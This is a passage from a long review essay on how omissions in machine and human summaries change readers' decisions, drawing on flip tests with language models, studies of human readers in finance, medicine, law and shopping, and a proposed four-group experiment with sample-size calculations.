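Lee and colleagues suspected that the summaries kept the main results but dropped the information needed to interpret them. They had a language model break each source into atomic facts and sort these into three groups. *Headline* facts give the main signal about the company, such as a rise in revenue. *Context* facts affect how to interpret a headline fact, such as a comparison, a cause or a caveat. The rest are *boilerplate*. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries.

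In one example, a summary of an earnings call by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin listed Golden Dome, an American missile-defence project, among the main new sources of growth. A second summary added that nobody could quantify the opportunity until the government had settled the project's design and budget. One of the model readers was neutral after reading the source or the second summary, but bullish after reading the first.

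Lee and colleagues tested whether missing context caused the flips. They took the summaries that had changed a decision, added the omitted context facts and had the model reread the summaries. For filings, 37% of the decisions changed back to the one made from the source.

The 37% of decisions restored by adding context facts is hard to interpret on its own. Some of the original flips were noise and could reverse on a second reading, whatever the researchers added. A longer text might also make the model more cautious, which would restore the decision if the source had supported a neutral one. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a placebo comparison, adding the same number of boilerplate facts or random facts from the same filing. These restored 16% to 19% of the decisions, so only the remaining 18 to 21 percentage points can be credited to the context facts themselves. The gap was smaller for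 earnings calls, where context facts restored 33% of decisions and the placebos restored 19% to 27%.

This is good evidence that missing context causes some flips. However, most flips in the filings did not reverse when the researchers restored the context. Missing headline facts or the wording of the summary might explain some of these. The experiment had no condition that restored only headline facts, so it can't show that context matters more than headline facts. The sorting also favoured the result somewhat, because the researchers told the model to label a fact as context if removing it would change how a reader interpreted a headline. They also restored context facts as a group, so the test does not identify which fact caused a given flip.

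### Do better instructions prevent flips?

Lee and colleagues tried several ways of making summaries that lead to the same decision as the source. The simplest was a prompt that asked for the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point. Another method merged summaries by two models into one. The most elaborate, Agentic Context Compression, gives the prompt from the first method to two models. An AI agent then checks the source wherever the two summaries differ and picks the better-supported one. The agent leaves that summary unedited, because in early trials its edits tended to make summaries worse.

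| What the model reader saw | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from the context prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Merged summary from two models | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Summary chosen by the agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Many of these differences could be due to chance. For filings, the context prompt and the agent's choice were both significantly better than the ordinary summary with either model reader. For earnings calls, the context prompt was not significantly better with either reader, and the agent's choice was significantly better only with Gemini. The agent's choice was never significantly better than the context prompt alone, and it was significantly better than the merged summary in only one of four comparisons, for filings read by Claude. For filings, it was also not significantly better than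 picking one of the two candidate summaries at random. A developer working with filings could therefore get most of the benefit just by changing the prompt.

It's less clear why the new prompt works. Besides a request for context, it included an explanation that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgement from the bullet points, and an instruction that the summary should lead to the same judgement as the source. The ordinary prompt was a request for the 20 most material facts, with no mention of a decision. Some of the improvement may come from stating the summary's purpose, which would support Spärck Jones's view that a summariser needs to know who will use the summary and for what.

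All of these flips came from a single round of summarising. Lee and colleagues warn that the losses may recur and grow when one model's summary becomes another model's input, though they did not test this. For example, one program might summarise the supplier's file, a second write a risk assessment from the summary, and a third recommend a decision from the assessment. If the first program drops the failed audit, the other two can't recover it unless they go back to the file. Even if each of the three steps independently kept 90% of the important facts, only about 73% would remain at the end.

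Many of the researchers work for companies that develop AI or manage investments, including LinqAlpha, LG AI Research, J.P. Morgan Chase, State Street and BlackRock. They also tried the agent's method in a commercial product that forecasts share returns. The correlation between forecast and actual returns was 23.8% higher with the agent's summaries than with ordinary summaries, and 8.3% higher than with the full documents. The paper gives only these relative gains, without the correlations themselves, so it is hard to judge how much they would be worth to an investor.

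### When the decision from the source is the worse one

If a forecast can improve when the model reads less, a flip does not always mean the summary is flawed. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example from medicine in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*. They used the records of 80 patients at a Berlin heart centre who needed a new aortic valve. A team of specialists had chosen open surgery for 24 of them and insertion through a catheter, which is less invasive, for the other 56.

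Nine language models faced the same choice as the specialists, ten times for each patient. They read either the original medical reports or a short case summary prepared by physicians, with or without a digest of the treatment guidelines. When the models read only the original reports, their agreement with the specialists (kappa) ranged from −0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.22. With the case summaries and guidelines, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.63. Adding the guidelines to the original reports made little difference for most models.

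Most of the models recommended the catheter too often when they read the original reports. In one case, PaLM 2, an older Google model, recommended it for a 56-year-old man on the grounds that he was severely frail and had already had heart surgery. Neither was true, and the specialists chose open surgery. If a good case summary had led the model to choose surgery too, a flip test would have counted the changed recommendation as a fault in the summary.

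The summaries may have helped partly because they included facts, such as surgical risk scores, that were missing or hard to find in the reports, and not only because they were shorter. The physicians filled in a template based on the specialists' own meeting record, which was not among the reports that the models read. The reports were also in German, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Current models would probably do better with long records, but an evaluator should still compare the decisions a model makes from the source with those of experts before treating the model's decisions as the standard.

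### Do models flip where people would?

A model that makes good decisions from the source may still be a poor substitute for a person. Suppose a purchasing officer and a model each judge 100 suppliers, once from the full file and once from a summary. The officer's decision flips for ten suppliers, and the model's flips for ten different ones. The model has therefore missed every omission that changed the officer's decisions. An evaluator could still mistake it for a good stand-in, because both have a flip rate of 10% and neither decision flips for the other 80 suppliers.

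Lee and colleagues tested no human analysts, so their flip rates describe only the two models. The studies below compared people and models on the same material. None restored omitted facts to a summary, but each shows whether people and models react to the same differences in a text.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied the legal precedent, which supported either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant's later behaviour, which had no bearing on the legal question. He had either expressed deep regret and worked for reconciliation after the war, or mocked the court and shown no remorse.

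Sympathy for the defendant still had a large effect on the judges. When precedent supported the conviction, they upheld it every time for the remorseless defendant but only 40% of the time for the remorseful one. GPT-4o upheld it in 96% and 100% of its runs, respectively. The judges' percentages are rough because each group was small, but the overall effect on them was statistically significant. An evaluator who used GPT-4o as the reader would conclude that a summary could safely leave out the defendant's remorse, even though it might change many judges' decisions.

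Unlike the judges, GPT-4o read its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the originals were too long for it. That may have affected how it applied the law, but it can't explain why the model ignored the defendant's character. Details about character appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

Asking judges which facts they need would not have solved the problem either, because their written reasons never mentioned sympathy for the defendant. Posner and Saran also prompted GPT-4o to decide as a federal judge would, but it still did not reproduce the judges' pattern.

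A more capable model can be even less like a human reader. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a more ordinary case, giving both the same documents. A passenger was severely injured in a car accident, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. Nebraska law would give her $750,000 for pain and other non-financial harm, while Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The correct answer depended on which state's court was hearing the case, where the accident happened and where the two people lived.

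GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap on the victim's compensation in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many of the judges thought the cap was unjust. Some older models, including GPT-4o, avoided the cap in much the same way.

A model reader could also raise false alarms in this case. In half of GPT-5's runs, the case was before a Wyoming court, which had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. GPT-5 always followed that rule, so omitting the place of the accident from a summary could easily change its decision in those runs. A judge who wanted the passenger to receive full compensation might decide the same way with or without that detail. An evaluator could not correct for this difference by assuming that people always respond to sympathetic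 details, because varying how likeable the driver and passenger were had no significant effect on the judges this time.

GPT-5 arguably decided this case better than the judges did. It may be useful for finding omissions that would mislead a reader who applies the law strictly, but it is a poor choice for predicting how a summary will affect the judges who use it.

Models and people can also disagree about which text is more useful. Huang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*, had three language models and three experienced investors predict short-term share movements from reports on the day's trading. The models averaged 62% accuracy with journalists' reports and 56% to 58% with two kinds of report by GPT-4o. The investors averaged 47% with the journalists' reports and 55% to 58% with GPT-4o's. A publisher who tested the reports on models would choose the journalists'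 version, which was the worst for the investors. Morning news summaries produced no such conflict, since none of the models or investors did best with the journalists' version.

Three people are far too few to settle the matter, and one of them scored 75% in a single condition, which raised the average. Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend models as standard evaluators, because people's decisions vary and a model with fixed settings gives repeatable results. Repeatability helps when comparing many summaries, but a repeatable test can still rank the wrong text higher every time.

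*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of replacing people's decisions with simulated ones. Participants decided whether a short text was written by a person or an AI, with the help of a machine-written explanation that pointed out features to look for. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Qwen 3.6, a language model told to act as a human participant, was right 76.4% of the time.

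Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI-written text and so needed the explanation less. A model reader of summaries could have a similar advantage if it has already learned the fact a summary omits. Lee and colleagues told their model readers to ignore outside knowledge, but also gave them the name of each company. If the models still used outside knowledge of these well-known firms, the omissions would have caused fewer flips than for a reader who had only the summary.

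Shu and colleagues then used the decisions to train a model to write better explanations. They trained one version on about 21,000 human decisions and another on the same number of decisions that Qwen made while simulating a participant. New participants were right 63.8% of the time with explanations from the first version, 55.2% with explanations from the second, and 50.2% with no explanation. Training on simulated decisions therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement that training on human decisions did. The result might differ for summaries, which pose a different task.

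Training a model reader on human decisions could reduce the problem, but it would not be easy. Shu and colleagues trained a small model to predict what people would decide after reading a text and an explanation. Given two explanations of the same text, the model picked the one that had led to more accurate human decisions 64.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the difference in human accuracy was at least 25 percentage points, it was right 72.4% of the time. Some of its apparent errors were probably noise, because only about four people had judged each explanation. For a flip test, a model reader has to predict how people's decisions change when the text changes. To calibrate one for summaries, evaluators would need more than about four human decisions for each version of a text, and collecting them would reduce the savings that make model readers attractive.

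## What happens when people decide from summaries?

In the older experiments, people who read summaries worked much faster than people who read the full text and were about as accurate. More recent studies have found that a summary with a different slant from its source can change what people say they would buy, and that a false detail in a summary can change what they remember. None of these experiments restored a single missing fact while keeping the rest of the summary the same, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect comes from omissions.

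### Judging whether a document is relevant

The first large test, SUMMAC, took place in 1998 as part of TIPSTER, a US government research programme on text processing. (It has no connection with the SummaC checker.) Mani, Klein and colleagues (2002) report the results in *SUMMAC*. Sixteen systems summarised news articles, and analysts read either an article or its summary and decided whether the article was relevant to a given topic. Summaries about 17% as long as the articles roughly halved the time per decision. Accuracy fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant.

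In a second task, the analysts sorted articles into categories using general-purpose summaries about a tenth as long as the articles. The summaries cut the time taken by 40%, and accuracy fell by 14%. That drop was not significant either, but it could easily be real and too small for the experiment to confirm.

A summary can omit a lot and still let readers judge whether an article is relevant. An article about a miners' strike will probably mention the strike in most of its paragraphs, so a reader can recognise the topic from almost any few sentences. But the supplier's file might mention the failed audit only once, so a summariser that picked sentences more or less at random could do well on relevance judgments and still mislead the purchasing officer most of the time.

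SUMMAC also scored its readers against other people's judgements of relevance, so its scores don't separate the effect of the summaries from ordinary disagreement between people. Suppose a reader and an outside assessor both read 100 articles in full and agree about 80 of them. Summaries that led the reader to the same judgements as the full articles would still score only 80%.

In *A Methodology for Extrinsic Evaluation of Text Summarization*, Dorr, Monz and colleagues (2005) proposed a solution called *relevance prediction*, which compares each reader's judgement from the summary with the same reader's judgement from the full text. The summary in the example would score 100%. They found this measure more reliable than agreement with outside assessors, so they could draw stronger conclusions about the benefits of summaries.

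Relevance prediction is essentially the flip rate that Lee and colleagues later measured with language models, except that the reader is a person and the score counts agreements instead of flips. It also needs a noise floor, and its readers have the same problem as Spärck Jones's librarians, who could hardly judge a summary afresh after reading the full review.

How much a summary helps also depends on the task. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, had people use summaries to answer questions about a text, classify it and judge its similarity to another text. Summaries were particularly useful for classification and similarity judgements, which depend on an overall impression, and less useful for answering questions. Omissions may explain the difference, because answering a question often depends on one specific fact. General, less detailed summaries from models without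 task-specific training also suited classification and similarity judgements better than question answering. A developer who tested summaries only on classification might therefore choose a summariser that drops details other readers need.

### Clinicians reading patient histories

*Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* (Scott, Hallett and Fettiplace, 2013) tested whether clinicians could use computer-generated summaries to find the facts they need before seeing a new patient. Twelve doctors and nine final-year medical students at a teaching hospital were asked to imagine an upcoming consultation with a newly referred cancer patient. Each answered ten questions about the patient's history, such as the stage of the cancer at diagnosis, the first course of chemotherapy and the site of any relapse.

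Each clinician did this for two real patients, using the original hospital records for one and three generated summaries for the other. Half the clinicians had the summaries for one patient and half for the other, and the researchers also varied which format came first. The clinicians had five minutes to read the documents first and could go back to them while answering.

Participants answered 80% of the questions correctly with the summaries and 75% with the full records. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the summaries cut the time taken by just over half, a significant reduction. Doctors and students did about equally well. In a questionnaire afterwards, most said they would use such summaries almost constantly, usually as a starting point.

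The result is favourable, but the sample is small. Clinicians gave about 210 answers with each format, so the true difference could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 13. The range is probably wider than that, because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar and there were only two patients.

Omissions also had little chance to cause harm in this experiment. Scott and colleagues asked about facts that their clinical advisers considered essential, and their program reported exactly those kinds of event, including diagnoses, operations and treatments. The program extracted events from the records into a structured history and turned them into sentences using fixed rules, not a language model, so it would rarely omit by chance a type of event that the rules covered. Readers of the full records might have done better on a question about something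 outside those rules, such as whether the patient had refused a treatment.

The clinicians' task was to gather information, and Scott and colleagues state that it did not include making a diagnosis. A wrong answer about the date of a relapse might or might not have affected the patient's care.

Clinicians who had the complete records still got only 75% of the essential questions right, which is perhaps the most useful result in the study. One patient's records consisted of 43 documents covering 32 consultations, so even essential facts were easy to miss. An evaluator who assumes that readers of the source know everything in it will therefore overestimate the damage a summary does.

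### Shoppers and altered product reviews

The clearest case of summaries changing people's choices comes from shopping. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models changed a text's sentiment when summarising it, then tested whether the changes affected readers.

For the first part, models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 broadcast interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The *framing change* rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from the original's. An earlier version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa and colleagues, 2025) reported an average rate of 21.86% across four models. Alessa and colleagues added two newer models in response to reviewers, and the final average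 was 26.42%.

| Model | Framing changed, product reviews | Framing changed, interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to the best current ones.

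Some of the measured changes are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made mistakes independently 8% of the time, it would label a review and a perfectly faithful summary differently in about 15% of cases, close to the rate of change measured for three of the models on product reviews. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, because GPT-4o-mini would tend to mislabel both versions of a review whose wording doesn't fit its stars. Still, an estimate of how often labelling errors alone produce a change would make the rates much easier to interpret.

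A change of label can also be harmless. In one example from the earlier version, a customer liked a tablet's apps and light weight but complained about its storage, battery and connection, and was returning it. GPT-3.5's summary kept the main complaints and the return but left out that the customer enjoyed the tablet most of the time, and the label went from neutral to negative. A shopper might well make the same decision from either text, since both mention the return.

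UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or machine summaries of such reviews. The researchers used summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading a review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

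The published abstract reports this result as people being "32% more likely" to buy. The purchase rate was about 31 percentage points higher with the summaries, or 60% higher in relative terms. If the two groups of readers were otherwise alike, at least 31 in every 100 decisions would have been different with the other text. The number could be higher, because the summaries may also have put some people off buying, which would have narrowed the gap.

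The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78, which would correspond to roughly 700 answers, or about ten per person. The test treats all the answers as independent, which overstates the certainty somewhat, but a gap this large would probably remain significant in a stricter analysis. The result for willingness to pay was also significant, in a model designed for repeated answers.

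The researchers deliberately chose extreme changes to test whether framing could affect decisions at all, so their result doesn't show how often such cases arise. In the earlier version's breakdown of the product reviews, only about 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If those summaries changed 31 of every 100 decisions based on them, a little over 1 in 100 decisions would change across all summaries.

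The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. Three of the four models in that version made reviews less positive about as often as more positive, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, made them less positive more than twice as often as more positive. So summaries don't generally make products sound better, and a shopper reading a random summary from one of these models could as easily be put off a good product as persuaded to buy a bad one.

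It is also unclear which difference between the summary and the review readers were responding to. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a summary that praised a headlamp as bright, versatile and perfect for camping. It left out that the reviewer had complained about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port, and had taken off two stars. Restoring the complaints might well have lowered the number of people who wanted the headlamp. But the summary was also shorter and more enthusiastic than the review, and either difference could have raised that number by itself.

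A third group of readers, given summaries that preserved the original framing, would have helped. If they had bought as often as the readers of the original reviews, shortness alone could not explain the result. A peer reviewer also asked how the machine summaries compared with human ones. Alessa and colleagues replied that human summaries are not a realistic alternative at the scale companies use language models. That answer is reasonable for a company deciding whether to deploy a model, but it leaves open whether the models distort reviews more than a person would.

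Asking the models to be careful made little difference. One prompt told Llama-3-8B not to leave out any portion of the text or alter its sentiment. Its framing change rate went from 14.5% to 15.2% for product reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews. The researchers tried 18 methods in all, and none worked across every model and type of text.

### Search summaries and readers' attitudes

A summary can also influence people who have other material in front of them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on one of four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary emphasising benefits, some had one emphasising harms, and the rest had none. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

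Attitudes moved in the direction of the summary. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations and those who read about harms were less favourable by 0.27. These effects are small, but a search engine can show the same summary to millions of people.

The results for behaviour and policy were weaker. Summaries about harms lowered people's stated intention to act by 0.21 standard deviations and their support for related policies by 0.23. Summaries about benefits had effects of 0.09 and 0.04, neither of them significant. Xu and colleagues still count all three hypotheses as supported, because they tested the two kinds of summary jointly. The difference in strength between the two kinds was not significant, so these results don't establish that only summaries about harms have an effect.

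A summary's position on the page mattered little. Summaries at the top had a larger effect on attitudes than those in the middle, but in separate tests of the two kinds of summary, the difference was clear only for summaries about harms. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

Summaries about benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew less about the topic. This fits the idea that a fact changes a decision only if the reader doesn't already know it or something equivalent. People who trusted AI more also changed their attitudes more, although trust had no significant effect on how much the summaries about harms did so.

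This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of omitting one side of a debate. Each summary emphasised one side, but the control group saw a page with no summary, so the other groups had extra text to read as well as a one-sided argument. Only an add-back test could show whether the missing side mattered. The experiment also measured attitudes and intentions, and it is unclear whether a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would change what someone does.

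Two other studies measured what people did. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* reports that, in a randomised experiment on a real video-sharing site, informative summaries reduced views because people got what they wanted from the summary and skipped the video. Summaries written to arouse curiosity increased engagement with history and humanities videos but reduced it for science videos, where they hindered people looking for information.

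The experiment did not measure omissions, but the drop in views is relevant to them because people who skip the source won't see the facts a summary leaves out. People may be less likely to look further when a summary seems complete, so a fluent summary with one important gap could do more harm than an obviously sketchy one.

The second study, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026), had a more favourable result. In two preregistered experiments on simulated social media sites, AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without a systematic increase in toxicity, though people also engaged less. The summaries helped the discussion on average despite whatever they left out, but individual readers may still have missed something important.

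### Missing events and false memories

Some readers have already seen the source and use a summary to refresh their memory. A police officer, for instance, might read a machine summary of camera footage before writing a report. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) examines both the errors in such summaries and how errors affect people's memories. Only the first part concerns omissions, though news coverage often conflated the two.

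In the first part, two consumer AI systems, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, summarised two short animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips differ only in whether the junction has a stop sign or a yield sign. Each system summarised each clip five times, with instructions to write at least 300 words and to be factual and neutral (SmarterArticles, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory*, 2026).

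Of the 20 summaries, 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, they omitted 51.6% of the central details. They also contained many other errors, including invented vehicles and, in one case, a statement that the pedestrian did not enter the road.

Leaving out the collision would almost certainly matter to anyone deciding whether to investigate the driver. But the cause is probably different from that of most omissions in text. When a language model drops a failed audit from a summary of a supplier's file, the sentence is in its input and the model does not select it. The video systems may never have recognised the collision, since any sensible standard of importance would rank it above everything else in a 25-second clip. If so, better instructions about what to include wouldn't help.

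Twenty summaries of two nearly identical animations are also far too few to estimate an error rate for video summaries in general. Real footage might be easier or harder to summarize, and a model that fails on one animation will tend to fail on the other.

In the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips and returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary. Some read an accurate summary, and others read one that the researchers had edited to change a stop sign to a yield sign, or the reverse. Everyone then answered 12 two-option questions. When asked which sign they had seen, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

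The participants still remembered the video well enough that 96.6% correctly said whether the scene took place by day or by night. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that the effect was the same whether people believed an AI or a human had written the summary, and that neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it protected them.

This is strong evidence that false details in summaries can distort memory, and it agrees with decades of psychological research. In experiments published in 1978, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed 1,242 people slides of a similar accident and found that misleading information about the road sign made their later answers less accurate. But the new study's reported gap is between accurate and misleading summaries, so some of it may come from accurate summaries reminding people of a sign they would otherwise have forgotten.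 A group with no summary would separate this reminder effect from the distortion.

The misleading summaries in the memory test replaced a true detail with a false one, and none left out the collision, so the test doesn't show how omissions affect memory. Someone who saw a car hit a pedestrian might well notice if a 300-word summary never mentioned it. A subtler omission might go unnoticed and make the detail harder to recall later, or it might have no effect.

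*Slip through the chat* has a similar limitation, because it tested false statements, which a faithfulness check could in principle catch. In the experiment, 180 people read three articles and then relied on the originals, on AI summaries or on conversations with an AI. Some of the summaries and conversations contained false information. People who had talked to a misleading chatbot were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as those who had only read the original, which suggests that conversation is a particularly effective way to mislead people.

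### Which effects could omissions explain?

In each of these experiments, the texts that readers compared differed in something other than missing facts.

| Experiment | Texts that readers compared | Differences besides missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| SUMMAC | Full articles and summaries | Length |
| Scott and colleagues | Hospital records and generated summaries | Length, wording and organisation |
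| Alessa and colleagues | Reviews and summaries chosen for a more positive framing | Length, wording and tone |
| Xu and colleagues | Search pages with and without a one-sided summary | Extra text and the position it supports |
| Sim and colleagues, memory test | Accurate and altered summaries | A false detail in place of a true one |

SUMMAC comes closest to isolating the effect of omission in general. Most summarisers of the 1990s copied sentences from the article, so they could not soften a complaint or invent a vehicle, although a copied sentence can still mislead without its neighbours. Any loss of accuracy was therefore mostly due to missing content. But the summaries left out more than four-fifths of each article at once, and the results don't show which of the missing sentences mattered. The results of DecSum's test with human readers don't show this either.

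A short text may also be easier to use, which can hide the harm done by its omissions. Suppose missing facts cause 5 wrong answers in 100 and the clearer layout prevents 10. The summary readers would score 5 points higher, as Scott's clinicians did, and the total would not show the errors caused by omissions. Omissions can therefore change decisions even when a study finds no difference between summary and source readers, or finds that summary readers do better.

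The form of a text can affect readers even when the facts are the same. Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from language models with learning from ordinary web searches across experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who used the models gained shallower knowledge. In one experiment, both groups saw the same facts, so omissions could not explain the difference. The smoothness of the summaries may have similarly influenced Alessa's shoppers, apart from any effect of the missing complaints.

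Sim's memory test has the tightest control of the five because its two kinds of summary were closely matched apart from the sign, but it isolates the effect of a false statement rather than an omission. Alessa's experiment measures a decision most directly, but it changes several features of the text at once. In the headlamp example, I think the missing complaints account for a good part of the effect, since a stiff headband is an obvious reason not to buy a headlamp, but the data don't rule out tone as the main cause.

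The readers in these studies also differ from the people whose decisions matter most in medicine and finance. Alessa described her test as low-stakes, and someone who only imagines buying a radio has little reason to look for what a summary leaves out. A doctor or a purchasing officer has more reason to check, but less time and a much longer source to read. Only Scott's clinicians faced anything like that situation, and their summaries came from a rule-based program that predates today's language models.

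## How would an experiment isolate the effect of one omission?

An experimenter could isolate the effect of one omission by randomly assigning readers to four versions of a document: the full source, the summary, the summary plus the omitted fact, and the summary plus an irrelevant fact of equal length. This proposed design combines methods from radiology, forensic science, survey research and economics, but none of the studies it draws on used it to test summaries on people. The closest precedent is the add-back test that Lee and colleagues ran on model readers.

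### Four versions of one file

Suppose each purchasing officer reads one version of the supplier's file and then approves or rejects the supplier. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | What the officers read | Share who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The full file | 10% |
| Summary | The summary | 80% |
| Audit | The summary plus the failed audit | 25% |
| Placebo | The summary plus an irrelevant fact | 70% |

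The gap of 70 percentage points between the source and summary groups measures the effect of everything that summarising changed, including length, wording and missing facts. Adding the audit lowers approvals by 55 points, but adding an irrelevant fact also lowers them by 10, perhaps because a longer text makes officers more cautious. The effect of the audit itself is therefore 45 points, the gap between the placebo and audit groups. The remaining 15 points between the audit and source groups must come from other omissions or from the form of the summary.

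Without the placebo group, the experimenter would attribute all 55 points to the audit. Lee and colleagues added placebo facts in their test of model readers for the same reason.

Even a seemingly irrelevant fact, such as a head-office move, could put some officers off, so other officers should first rate the candidate facts for relevance. Using different irrelevant facts for different groups of placebo readers would keep the result from depending on one odd choice.

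An added fact may also influence readers because it stands out. If the experimenter adds "Failed its latest safety audit" to the end of a polished summary, officers may read it as a special warning. Putting the placebo fact in the same place helps, but a prominent position probably increases the influence of bad news more than that of a headcount. It would be better to write both facts in the summary's style, put them where the summarising program would have put them, and vary the position between readers.

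The problem is worse when the same people see a text before and after the addition, because they know which fact is new. In *Impact of Next-Generation Sequencing on Surgical Decision-Making in Branch-Duct IPMN*, 130 physicians chose how to manage patients with a type of pancreatic cyst, then chose again after seeing a genetic test result. Agreement between physicians rose from 56.6% to 79.5%. The test was probably informative, but knowing which fact was new may also have affected their choices.

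### How often do people reverse their own decisions?

People's decisions also have a noise floor. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, analysed the diagnoses of 102 radiologists who judged the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed 21% of the diagnoses. Thirteen physicians who judged images of the lower spine twice changed about 13%.

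People in other professions are similarly inconsistent. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after seven months without telling them that they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Most changes were to "inconclusive", not to the opposite answer. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists who rescored tumour samples on a second day changed 4.1% of their results with one cut-off and 8.6% with another.

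Most of these tasks involve images or tissue samples, not documents. Decisions about treatment may be less stable. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which surgeons judged 19 test cases more than once. In 12 cases, at least 20% of the responses changed. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on how consistently professionals repeat their judgements and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". An experimenter should therefore measure the noise floor for the task being studied instead of using a figure from another task.

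In the four-group design, each officer decides only once, so the experimenter cannot observe anyone reversing a decision. Instead, the experimenter can use a separate set of officers to establish the *usual source decision*, the one that most readers of the full file make. The noise floor is then the share of the source group who decide differently.

Litvinova and colleagues give a formula that connects departures with reversals. If every reader has the same probability *P* of making the usual decision, and each reading is independent, the probability that one reader gives two different answers is

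*I* = 2*P*(1 − *P*).

The spine readers' reversal rate of 13% corresponds to a departure rate of 7%, and the radiologists' 21% to about 12%. The correspondence is less exact for real readers, because they differ from one another. For example, if 7% of officers reject every supplier on principle, they will depart from a usual decision to approve but will never reverse their own decisions.

Reversals are also more common in some cases than in others. Litvinova and colleagues found that experts were more likely to change their minds about cases on which other experts disagreed, and Ulery and colleagues found that the variation occurred mostly on certain pairs of prints. A test using only borderline suppliers would therefore have a high noise floor, while one using only obvious cases might not detect any omission that changed decisions.

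Fahed, Darsaut and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring clinical uncertainty and equipoise by applying the agreement study methodology*, suggest a sensible mixture of clear and uncertain cases. To study decisions about removing blood clots after a stroke, they chose 41 patients, of whom about a third were clear candidates, a third were clearly unsuitable and a third were in between. The 86 clinicians were widely split over many of the patients. When a document has no usual decision, the experimenter can compare the share of each group that approves, as in the supplier table.

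### How many readers would it take?

Suppose 7% of readers depart from the usual source decision after reading the source, and 15% do so after reading the summary. The standard approximation for comparing two proportions gives the number of readers needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.15 − 0.07)² ≈ 236.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With four groups of 236, testing one omission in one document takes 944 readers.

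Reader studies in radiology are much smaller. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found a median of six readers per study, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten. So few readers can be enough because each one judges many cases and the researchers want an average over all of them. An average over many documents would not show whether one omission matters.

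The number of readers needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the approval rates were 70% and 25%, as in the invented results for the placebo and audit groups, about 20 officers per group would be enough. But if restoring a fact removed only half the excess departures, the experimenter would have to distinguish 15% from 11%, which takes about 1,100 readers per group. A higher noise floor also raises the number. Detecting the same 8-point increase from a floor of 12% would take about 326 readers per group.

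### One version each, or several?

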